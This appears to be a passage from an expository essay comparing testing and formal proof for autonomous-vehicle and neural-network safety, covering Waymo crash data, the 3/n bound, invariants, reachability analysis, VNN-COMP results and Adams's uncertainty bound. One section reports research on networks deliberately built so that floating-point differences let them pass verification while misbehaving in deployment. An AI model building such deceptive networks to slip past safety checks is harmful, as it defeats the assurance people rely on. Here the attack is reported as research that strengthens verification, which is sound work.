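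Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo’s cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

### What testing takes for granted

The derivation of 3/n has four premises: the trials are a fair sample of the conditions of use, they are independent, the system stays the same, and the tester recognises every failure. Only observation can support these premises, so they are as empirical as a premise about the strength of the brakes.

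If all 3,000 approaches took place on dry roads, they provide no evidence about wet ones. Suppose a tenth of the approaches in service are on wet roads. The car could hit the obstacle on every one of those, an overall failure probability of about 1 in 10, and the test record would be the same. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it for one environment from tests in another.

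A tester can adjust the bound for new conditions, but only with a further premise. If no kind of approach is more than k times as common in the new conditions as in the test, the failure probability is at most k times as high, and the bound becomes 3k/n. In a town where wet roads are twice as common and everything else is the same, 3,000 approaches without a failure support a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the new conditions include snow and the test had none, no value of k is large enough. Waymo's record has this gap, because snowfall is negligible in the cities where its cars operate. The company also leaves freeways out of the comparison, because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

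An average over several places can also hide differences between them. AutoGuide reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that the advantage IIHS found did not extend to Texas. Waymo's figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes, but they cover more driving and a different class of crash, so both findings may be right.

Independence fails when trials share a cause of success or failure. Suppose the tester makes 100 approaches at each of 30 sites, and whether the camera judges the distance correctly depends entirely on the site. After the first approach at each site, the other 99 add no information, so the tester has 30 independent trials, not 3,000, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

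A software update changes the system that the tester has sampled, so without further premises n goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time. Developers, however, usually assume that the new version is at least as good as the old, particularly if they changed it only to remove a fault. Waymo pools the crashes of all its software versions, partly because dividing the record would leave too few miles to analyse. A fleet that drives five million miles a week would need 55 weeks on a single version, with no deaths, to reach Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles.

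A collision with an obstacle is easy to recognise, but other failures are a matter of judgement. IIHS researchers read accounts of 736 crashes and decided which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that only 22 per cent qualified, so counting every crash as a failure would have given more than four times as many. The crash record for human drivers is also incomplete, because police never hear of roughly half of all crashes. If a tester notices only half of the failures that occur, a clean record supports an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n, and the tester may not know what fraction has gone unnoticed.

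Testers can make these premises explicit too, and careful ones do. Waymo reports alongside its results that its data include no snow and pool software versions, and that human crashes are under-reported. However, a tester can calculate 3/n without thinking about any of the four premises, whereas no one can prove that the braking car stops without putting some bound on its deceleration. The proof does not force anyone to notice assumptions already built into the model, such as that the obstacle stands still.

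### Getting more from fewer trials

Several methods promise a stronger conclusion than 3/n for the same effort. Each of them adds premises.

Developers can repair a program as tests reveal its faults and then extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli re-analysed, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over five repairs. By their fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and the last of the 23 faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain are rarely triggered. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The extrapolation also assumes that the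 trend continues beyond the range anyone can observe.

Another method is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. A tester can measure the individual rates in a reasonable time, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. Measuring the rate of simultaneous failure directly takes as long as testing a single highly reliable system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, versions fail together a thousand times as often as independence predicts, yet a tester would probably see no joint failure in a hundred years.

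In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. However, doubts about the software that supplies the simulated inputs and the software that judges the results limit confidence in the outcome of such tests.

*Rare-event simulation* reduces the number of runs further. In one version, the analyst simulates many approaches, keeps the 10% that came closest to a collision, and restarts from those with fresh random disturbances. If each step has a probability of 1 in 10, six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million, so a few thousand runs can replace millions. But the simulator has to be accurate in the last moments before a collision, and the analyst has to know how often rare conditions occur, even though real observations are scarcest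 there. If the simulated camera never mistakes a reflection on a wet road for open space, no number of runs will reveal that the real one does. The result is a model guarantee that includes a probability, and it applies to the real car only if the empirical premises connecting the two are true.

*Conformal prediction* bounds a trained network's errors without assuming anything about how the network works. An engineer shows the camera 999 scenes whose distances a laser has measured, and notes the network's largest error. If the next scene comes from the same source as the 999, so that any of the 1,000 was equally likely to produce the largest error, the chance that the new error exceeds the old maximum is at most 1 in 1,000. This is useful for supporting a perception contract, which means testing a premise of a proof instead of the whole car. It needs as many measured scenes as ordinary sampling,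 about a million to bound the chance at one in a million. Its main premise, that new scenes come from the same source, is also hard to maintain in a closed loop, because the car's own actions may lead to pictures unlike those the engineer collected.

### Effects that no model contains

Tests of the real system reflect the effects of everything in it, including whatever the designers overlooked. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler, who favour formal methods, discuss flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter, that exposed unexpected interactions and oversights in how its parts fitted together. A proof about a model that omitted those interactions would not have helped to find them.

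A tester also doesn't need a formal specification of the world. IIHS's standard, what a reasonable person would report, would be very hard to write as a formula, but researchers could apply it to several hundred crashes. The advantage is greatest where people are involved. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from its benchmark for human drivers. Those crashes and near misses depended on what real pedestrians did, but nobody had to describe that behaviour mathematically to count the injuries.

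But Waymo's cars drove those 271.3 million miles among the public only after the company had judged them safe enough to carry passengers without a driver. To approve a new version for release, Waymo relies on a *safety case* rather than the crash record. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, supported by evidence that engineers can gather before release.

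## Deduction inside the model: how one proof covers infinitely many cases

Defenders of proof also answer the reduction claim by pointing out that a single proof covers infinitely many cases, more than any tester could try. In a model of a car, speed, distance and sensor error can each take any value in a range, so the combinations are *uncountable*, meaning even an endless list could not contain them all. Bohrer and Platzer (2021), in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that a proof can show a model is correct for all of its "uncountably many behaviors and states".

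A short proof can cover infinitely many cases because it uses only facts that every case shares. Take the claim that x(1 − x) is at most ¼ for every number x. Trying values of x would never settle it, but ¼ − x(1 − x) equals (x − ½)², and no square is negative. This algebra doesn't depend on the value of x, so it holds for every x. The braking proof likewise uses the fact that the speed is at most 20 m/s, but not the exact speed.

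### Invariants

The braking proof covers a single manoeuvre. A controller that makes a new decision every half second can produce an unlimited variety of journeys, some of them very long. To cover them all, one can look for an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The proof then consists of three checks:

1. Every initial state satisfies the condition.
2. If a state satisfies the condition, so does every state that the system can reach from it in one step.
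3. Every state that satisfies the condition is safe.

The first two checks together imply that the condition holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on for every later step. Given this, the third check implies that the system is always safe.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, describe a car that approaches a fixed obstacle and repeatedly chooses whether to accelerate or brake, with at most T seconds between choices. A disturbance of limited size can strengthen or weaken the car's response. Let a be the strongest acceleration that can result and b the weakest braking. If the car's speed is v and the gap to the obstacle is g, the condition

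g > v²/2b

means that the car has room to stop, and it can serve as the invariant. The car may brake at any time, but it may accelerate only if it would still have room to stop after T seconds of the strongest acceleration:

g − (vT + aT²/2) > (v + aT)²/2b.

The first check holds because we assume the car starts with room to stop. The third holds because a gap larger than v²/2b is larger than zero. For the second, if the car brakes from speed v to speed w, it covers at most (v² − w²)/2b, which leaves a gap of more than w²/2b, enough to stop from its new speed. If it accelerates, the rule ensures that it will have room to stop even after maximum acceleration until the latest possible next decision. Weaker acceleration or an earlier decision leaves it more room.

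For example, let a be 3 m/s², b 8 m/s² and T half a second. A car at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop. If it accelerates for half a second, it covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s, from which it needs another 28.9 m to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the gap is more than 39.3 m. The proof covers every sequence of choices and disturbances, on a drive of any length. Fulton and Platzer argue against ignoring a disturbance with a probability of only 5 per cent, since it may still happen at some point on a long drive.

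Finding an invariant can take ingenuity. "The car has not reached the obstacle" is true throughout every journey, but it fails the second check because a car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it and crashes a moment later. The condition about stopping distance works because it excludes that state. No algorithm can settle every question of this kind, so Fulton and Platzer combine human effort with partial automation in KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking such proofs.

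### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* is more automatic. Instead of guessing an invariant, a program calculates where the system can go:

1. Start with a set that contains every initial state.
2. Calculate a set that contains every state the system can reach from there in one step. If the exact set is too complicated, use a larger and simpler one.
3. If the new set contains an unsafe state, stop without a proof.
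4. If the new set lies inside the sets already calculated, stop. The system is safe for ever.
5. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the new set.

Suppose a car's steering halves its distance from the centre of the lane at every step, and gusts of wind then push it up to 0.1 m to either side. If the car starts within 0.1 m of the centre, it is within 0.15 m after one step, 0.175 m after two and 0.1875 m after three. These bounds approach 0.2 m without reaching it, so a program that calculated each one exactly would never finish. But if the program enlarges the bound to 0.2 m, the next step gives half of 0.2 plus 0.1, which is 0.2 again. The program has then found an invariant, meaning that a car within 0.2 m of the centre stays within 0.2 m at every later step.

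Enlarging a set keeps the proof valid, because the larger set still contains every state the car can enter. But it may also contain unsafe states that the car can never enter, and then the program stops without a proof even though the system is safe. In 2021, Bohrer and Platzer described the limits of two leading programs. SpaceEx could handle more than 100 variables, but only if the equations of motion were close to linear. Flow* could handle non-linear equations, but could guarantee safety only for a limited time. Theorem proving avoids both restrictions but requires more human work.

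### Bounds on a neural network

The same idea works for a neural network. Consider a very small one with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

z = h₁ − h₂ + 1

Larger networks repeat these operations many times, with other weights in place of the plus and minus signs. Suppose the specification requires z to be greater than 0.4 for every permitted input.

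*Interval bound propagation* passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Since x + y lies between 0 and 2, so does h₁. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives a lower bound on z of 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. That is below 0.4, so there is no proof yet. The true minimum of z is 1. The bound is too low because it combines values that can't occur together, since h₁ is 0 only when x is 0 and h₂ is 1 only when x is 1.

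A program can improve the bound by splitting the inputs into smaller regions and repeating the calculation in each. Here y runs from 0 to 1 throughout:

| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Range of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 3 |

The two halves cover every permitted input, and z is at least 0.5 in both, so the specification holds. Programs that split regions this way use *branch and bound*. The best ones also track how neurons depend on one another, which gives tighter bounds and requires fewer splits.

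In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) tried interval bounds without splitting on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The bounds proved the specification on boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the required region, but were inconclusive from 64 per cent upwards. Agarwal attributes the inconclusive results to the limits of the method. However, the network gave the right answer at only 95 per cent of the points on a test grid, so it may have violated the specification in part of the region.

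### Tests and the points between them

A verification program is *sound* if it never reports a proof of something false about the model. Such a program therefore cannot report that a model is safe if the model fails anywhere, however small the region of failure. Random tests will probably miss a small enough region. Agarwal describes two systems that behave identically except on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, where one outputs 1 and the other 0, so only a test inside that interval can distinguish them.

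*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, meaning that a violation may still exist. On one set of 21 problems, the two leading programs each found counterexamples to 12, while SobolBox found 10 and incurred two penalties. This suggests that it called two unsafe networks safe, although the organisers also penalised programs that failed to supply a valid counterexample.

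Tests can establish something about untested points, but only with a premise about what happens between them. Suppose a system has one input between 0 and 1, and a safety margin that must stay above zero. The premise is that the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of input. A tester measures it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, which takes 101 tests. No point is more than 0.005 from a test, so the margin there is at most

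10 × 0.005 = 0.05

lower than at the nearest test. If every measured margin is above 0.05, the margin is positive everywhere, and the tests together with the premise prove the whole interval safe.

With six inputs, the same grid needs 101⁶ tests, or about a trillion, which would take more than 33 years at a thousand tests a second. The premise must also cover changes to several inputs at once, so the margin can change by at most 10 when no input changes by more than 1.

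If the system is a neural network, one can derive the premise from its weights. In the small network above, x + y and x − y each change by at most twice the larger of the changes in x and y, so z changes by at most four times that amount. A grid with a spacing of 0.25 has 25 points, and the lowest value of z on it is 1. Every input is within 0.125 of a grid point in each direction, so z is never below 1 − 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. The 25 tests therefore prove the specification, but only in combination with the bound derived from the weights.

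A tester who cannot read the weights might estimate the rate of change from the tests, by taking the largest difference between neighbouring points. This estimate is unreliable because a sharp dip between two tests, the kind of failure the tester needs to rule out, would leave both measurements unchanged. The 3/n bound requires no premise about the rate of change, but it cannot rule out failure at any particular untested point.

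### What the coverage leaves out

A proof covers no case outside the model. Fulton and Platzer's guarantee holds only if their equations describe the car's motion accurately. They therefore derive a *monitor* from the model, a formula that the car can evaluate as it drives to check whether its motion fits the equations. If it doesn't, the guarantee no longer applies, though the car can try to return to conditions that the model describes.

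A proof can also establish the wrong property. Many proofs about image classifiers concern *robustness*, which means that small changes to a picture do not change the label the network gives it. If a network labels a picture of a lorry as a bird, one may be able to prove that it does the same for infinitely many similar pictures. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a specification for the component of a vehicle that distinguishes people from other objects. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This is easier to state but harder to prove, because the proof must connect the picture to the distance.

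The verification program itself may have faults. The VNN-COMP competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It also includes problems with known answers and problems whose counterexamples are rarely found by ordinary searches. In the main track, 8 of the 13 programs incurred at least one penalty. Some penalties were for missing or invalid counterexamples, including many of the 955 given to a program with a fault in its code for writing out counterexamples. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, incurred no penalties, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

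The results of one contest are weak evidence that a program is sound, because the program may have faults that none of the problems exposed. It would be better for each program to output a proof that a small independent checker could confirm, since one would then need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues regard such proofs as a long-term goal for the contest.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

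The calculations above treat x, y and z as real numbers. Computers usually use *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In the common 64-bit format, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ from itself before adding 1 gives 1. When a computer divides a long sum between processors, the order may vary between runs. The running network therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

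In 2021, Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker could exploit this gap if the verification program and the deployed network used different precisions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extended the attack to differences in the order of operations. They modified a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on how the computer did the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at another.

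Szász and colleagues then tested eight well-known verification programs on their modified networks. Every program failed on two kinds of attack, one that depended on precision and one on the order of addition. The second did not take effect in any of the eight computing environments they tried, but the first did, and the programs had still certified the network as robust on some images. They had designed these networks to deceive, so their results do not show that ordinary networks often fail in this way. If a network meets its specification with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, the gap makes no difference. But someone has to bound that error, and the network may come from an attacker.

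Putting the computer's arithmetic into the model would close the gap. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are valid for the deployed network if the verification program uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as that network. The proof then has a further empirical premise, that the deployed computer does the arithmetic this way. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for proofs that use a bound on the rate of change, like the one in the grid example. Testing the deployed network has the advantage of automatically using the deployed arithmetic, but a test covers only the inputs and the order of operations that occurred in it.

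### The size of systems that people can verify

Eleven teams entered the 2026 contest, compared with the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems were about tiny text classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Those classifiers read 30 numbers that summarise a sentence, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the summary. Results for other groups of problems give a better idea of the range:

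| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Recognising digits and small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Sorting small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
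| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The programs have improved greatly on the aircraft problems. These problems once took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem. For the 100-class task, the proposers had already removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the 160 solved problems were among the harder ones.

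The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard a problem about it is to verify. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, but some problems about it allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values. One group of problems is about two image classifiers that are transformers, the family of networks behind modern language models. Their proposers kept them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale and the limited range of properties that people can specify as current challenges in verifying neural networks.

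The difficulty comes partly from the number of cases. The operation max(0, …) has one case for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, so a network with 300 such neurons, like those that advise aircraft, could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Bounds often show which case applies for many neurons at once, but they aren't guaranteed to. The general problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast algorithm for every instance would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

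Agarwal combines this result with another to argue that no method can be at once sound, *complete* (certifying every safe system over its whole range of inputs) and *tractable* (running in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the system). The first part of the argument uses NP-completeness. In the second, Agarwal argues that a tractable method can examine only finitely many inputs, and that a safe system and an unsafe one may agree on all of them.

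The second part limits testing but not proof, because it counts only the inputs that someone tries. Interval bounds use the weights and cover a continuous range of inputs without trying any of them. Anyone who reads the code of Agarwal's two example systems, which differ only between 0.04 and 0.06, can tell them apart immediately. The first part does apply to proofs, but it concerns the hardest cases, so a fast method may still succeed on the network that an engineer wants to use.

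Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0 per cent that no change of up to 2/255 in the pixel values would make it wrong. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 problems across six such networks remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

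Verified closed-loop systems are smaller still. In the problems about safety certificates, a network learns a candidate invariant for a controlled system, and the verification program checks whether every step preserves it. The winner proved six of the twelve candidates correct and found counterexamples to the other six. Each system's state has two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds, and none of the systems has a camera. The model includes the equations of motion and the controller.

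A camera adds thousands of inputs, and someone has to specify which pictures can occur. The problems about images of a vehicle ahead avoid this difficulty by using one network to generate a picture of the vehicle from its distance and four numbers describing the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification limits its error. α,β-CROWN proved eight of these specifications and refuted twelve. A proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the stated range, but it applies to a real camera only if the generator can also produce the pictures the camera will take.

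## Probability theory: how confidence in the premises becomes confidence in the system

A conditional proof shows that a system is safe if its premises are true, but engineers are never completely certain of the premises. They need to know how much their doubts about the brakes, the computer and the camera should add to their doubt that the car is safe. In the 1960s the philosopher Ernest Adams proved a simple limit on that added doubt, which lets engineers compare a proof numerically with a series of tests.

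### Adams's bound

The *uncertainty* of a statement is the probability that it is false, so a statement with a probability of 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.01. Adams's bound applies to any valid argument, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are:

*The uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises.*

The proof has three steps.

1. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, because the argument is valid. The uncertainty of the conclusion is therefore at most the probability that at least one premise is false.
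2. With two premises, that probability equals the sum of their uncertainties minus the probability that both are false. It cannot be more than the sum.
3. By the same reasoning, each further premise adds at most its own uncertainty.

Adams published a proof in 1965 and Patrick Suppes another in 1966, although Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, note that probability theorists apparently knew the result well. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the second step with a matchbox. Two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a box of length 1, must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, two premises with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 are both true with probability at least 0.7.

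An engineer who is 99 per cent sure of each of the five premises in the braking example should therefore be at least 95 per cent sure that the car will stop. Edgington points out that the argument need not be valid by its logical form alone, as long as the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true. The braking argument meets this condition if we take for granted the laws of motion and that the obstacle stands still. Otherwise these are further premises with their own uncertainties.

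The bound is weak for an argument with very many premises. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each statement of the form "this ticket will lose" has an uncertainty of one in a million. Together, these statements imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. The bound allows a false conclusion here because the uncertainties of the premises add up to 1.

### Why the sum can be pessimistic

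The uncertainty of the conclusion can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties only if no two premises are false together. Suppose each of the five premises has an uncertainty of 1 per cent. The probability that at least one is false is 5 per cent if they are never false together, 4.9 per cent if they are independent, and 1 per cent if they are always false together. Heavy rain would make the true figure lower than the sum, because it both weakens the brakes and obscures the camera.

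The conclusion may also be true when a premise is false. A car that brakes at 7.8 m/s² instead of 8 still stops in time, but the sum counts this case as a collision.

The simple sum is also too pessimistic when premises are redundant. Suppose the car also has a radar, and brakes as soon as either the camera or the radar gives a distance of 39 m or less. The proof then needs only one of them to be accurate to within 3 m. If each has an uncertainty of 2 per cent, the simple sum includes 4 per cent for the two sensors, although the argument fails only if both are wrong, which has a probability of at most 2 per cent. Adams and Levine give a refined bound that allows for this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains how to calculate it. Each premise's uncertainty is divided by the size of the smallest group containing that premise such that the argument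 fails if the whole group is removed but holds if any member remains. The camera and the radar form a group of two, so each contributes 1 per cent. A premise that belongs to no such group is irrelevant and contributes nothing.

Neither bound assumes that the premises are independent. Independence is itself an empirical premise, and engineers often have no evidence for it. Adams and Levine calculate how much difference it can make. Suppose a car has three distance sensors, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and uses the middle one of their three estimates. That estimate is reliable if at least two sensors are right. If the sensors fail independently, at least two are wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But if they always fail in pairs, with each pair failing 5 per cent of the time, the figure is 15 per cent, so the car would do better with one sensor. Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively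 deductive" if it is valid but only an assumption of independence makes its conclusion probable.

### Checking every premise on the whole car

Adams's bound applies to frequencies as well as to degrees of belief. If the braking proof is correct, the car can hit the obstacle only on an approach where at least one premise is false. The rate of collisions is therefore no higher than the rate of approaches with a false premise.

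Suppose engineers fit the car with instruments, make 3,000 approaches, and find that all five premises hold every time. The 3/n rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, after n independent trials with no failures. The engineers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that all five premises hold on at least 999 approaches in 1,000. It follows from the proof that collisions happen on at most 1 approach in 1,000.

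But the car also stopped in time on all 3,000 approaches. A tester who ignored the instruments and didn't know about the proof could have claimed the same 1 in 1,000 bound from that record. The proof has not improved the bound, so the reduction claim is right in this case.

The proof can even lead to a worse bound. If the car slowed at only 7.9 m/s² on one of the approaches and still stopped in time, the tester has recorded no failures and the tester's bound is still 3/n. The engineers have recorded a false premise, so their bound rises to 4.7/n, or about 1.6 in 1,000.

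### Checking the premises separately

Now suppose the engineers gather evidence for each physical premise in a different place. They test the brakes 300,000 times on a bench that reproduces the car's load and the grip of its tyres, and they measure the delay 300,000 times on another bench. For the camera, they use recordings of 100,000 approaches by people driving ordinary cars, with a laser measuring the true distance for each picture. They find no violation of any premise.

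To keep 95 per cent confidence in the final result, the engineers divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the three premises, giving each 1.67 per cent. At that level, n trials without a failure give a bound of about 4.1/n instead of 3/n.

| Premise | Clean trials | Upper bound on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s² | 300,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
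| At most 0.5 s passes before full braking | 300,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| Every estimate in an approach is within 3 m | 100,000 | 4.1 in 100,000 |
| All three hold | | 6.8 in 100,000 |

The argument uses Adams's bound twice, first to guarantee at least 95 per cent confidence that all three limits are correct, and then to show that, if they are, the collision rate is at most their sum, about 7 in 100,000. This is about a fifteenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit obtained by testing the whole car 3,000 times. The result applies only to approaches that meet the two conditions of use, which the car can monitor.

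The engineers needed 700,000 trials to reach this figure, while a tester could have reached it with about 44,000 collision-free approaches in the whole car. If the engineers had made the 100,000 recorded approaches in the car and let it brake, they could have claimed 3 in 100,000 without any proof. So the proof does not yield more information per trial, and the advantage of the separate evidence has other causes.

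The evidence may be much easier to collect. Bench tests need no track or obstacle and can run unattended, and no one gets hurt if the brakes fail. People can record approaches during ordinary journeys, in cars with different brakes and no automatic braking. These recordings are relevant because this controller does nothing until it triggers the brakes, so the earlier pictures don't depend on whether a person or the controller is in charge. This reasoning would not apply to a car that steers by its camera, because a wrong estimate can take that car to a position from which no human driver has recorded a picture.

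The engineers can also reuse the evidence after changing the controller. Suppose they trigger the brakes at 45 m instead of 39 m. The true distance is then at least 42 m when the brakes are triggered, and the car still needs at most 35 m to stop. If the new code is no slower and the first estimate is above 45 m, all 700,000 trials still count as evidence. A tester who has only the test record of the whole car has to start testing again or find another reason to think that the old record applies.

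Finally, the result does not depend on how often each case covered by the theorem occurs. Suppose a tenth of the tester's 3,000 approaches were faster than 15 m/s, but half of the approaches in service are. Fast approaches are then five times as common as in the test, so the tester's bound weakens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The theorem covers every speed up to 20 m/s, so a different mix of speeds does not weaken the separate bounds, provided the premises are no more likely to fail at high speed. A change in the weather could still weaken them, because rain affects whether the premises are true.

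### The premise that a bench resembles the road

The figure of 7 in 100,000 holds only if each set of trials is a fair sample of what the car will meet. This is harder to justify for bench tests than for road tests. Deceleration depends on the tyres, the surface and the slope as well as on the brakes, so the bench has to reproduce all of these in the right proportions. Even 300,000 tests without a failure on a dry surface are no evidence about braking on a wet road.

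Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, say that an assessor who doubts whether the test cases are representative must include that doubt in the estimated probability of failure. That doubt can easily dominate the result. If an engineer is 99 per cent sure that the benches resemble the road, the remaining 1 per cent of doubt is almost 150 times as large as 7 in 100,000. More bench tests would not reduce it, but comparing a few hundred bench results with measurements from real roads might.

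A tester who drives the whole car on a track faces the same problem. Testing on the roads where people will use the car requires fewer assumptions, so a smaller number of road trials can provide stronger evidence than a large number of bench trials.

### From single pictures to whole drives

The camera premise in the table concerns a whole approach, during which every estimate has to be within 3 m. Engineers often measure a network's errors picture by picture instead, and the results can sound much better than they are. Suppose the estimate is wrong by more than 3 m in only 1 picture in 100,000, and a proof needs it to be right throughout a drive of 10,000 pictures, about 17 minutes at ten pictures a second. The proof then has 10,000 premises about the camera, and Adams's bound on the risk for the drive is

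10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1.

A guarantee that may fail on one drive in ten is of little use. As in the lottery, each premise is almost certain, but there are too many of them for us to be almost certain that all are true.

The true risk may be much lower, because perception errors cluster. If low sun causes a perception error, it may do so in a hundred pictures in a row. Errors in 1 picture in 100,000 would then amount to one such episode in 10 million pictures, or in about 1,000 drives. But clustering also makes a common remedy ineffective, because averaging several successive estimates removes isolated errors but not an error that lasts for ten seconds.

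It also means that engineers can't treat successive pictures as independent trials. Suppose they record 300 drives of 10,000 pictures each and find no error. If they counted 3 million independent pictures, they would claim at most one error in a million pictures, and Adams's bound would limit the risk for a drive to 1 in 100. Counting 300 drives gives the same limit, 3/300, without assuming that the pictures are independent, so counting pictures adds an implausible premise without lowering the limit. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise count demands rather than single cycles of a controller. For a reactor's protection system, one *demand* is the whole course of events from the departure from safe operation to the shutdown. Months of normal running may separate demands, so it is reasonable to assume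 that they are independent.

### The probability of perfection

A premise about brakes can hold on one approach and fail on the next. A premise about software doesn't vary this way, because a program that contains a fault contains it on every approach, even if the fault causes a collision on only one in a million. Formal verification is meant to show that there are no faults, while the requirements for an aircraft or a reactor specify how rarely it may fail, so someone has to connect the absence of faults to a failure rate.

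*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) shows a gap between the verification work required and the reliability expected in the guidelines then used for airliner software. Developers had to meet 65 objectives for software whose failure would be "hazardous", which corresponds to a failure rate of about one in 10 million hours. They had to meet 66 for software whose failure would be "catastrophic", which corresponds to about one in a billion hours. The additional objective was a more thorough kind of test coverage, and nobody could explain why it should make software a hundred times more reliable.

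Bev Littlewood had proposed a solution about a decade earlier. He treated meeting the objectives as evidence that the software is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. An assessor may not accept this outright but still consider it more probable for software that has met stricter objectives. The *probability of perfection* is the probability the assessor assigns to the software being perfect. Perfection requires more than correctness, because a program may satisfy a specification that leaves out something essential.

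The connection to reliability takes one line of probability theory:

P(failure) = P(failure if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

Perfect software does not fail, so the first term is zero. Imperfect software fails with probability at most 1, so the second term is at most P(imperfect). The probability of failure is therefore no greater than the probability of imperfection.

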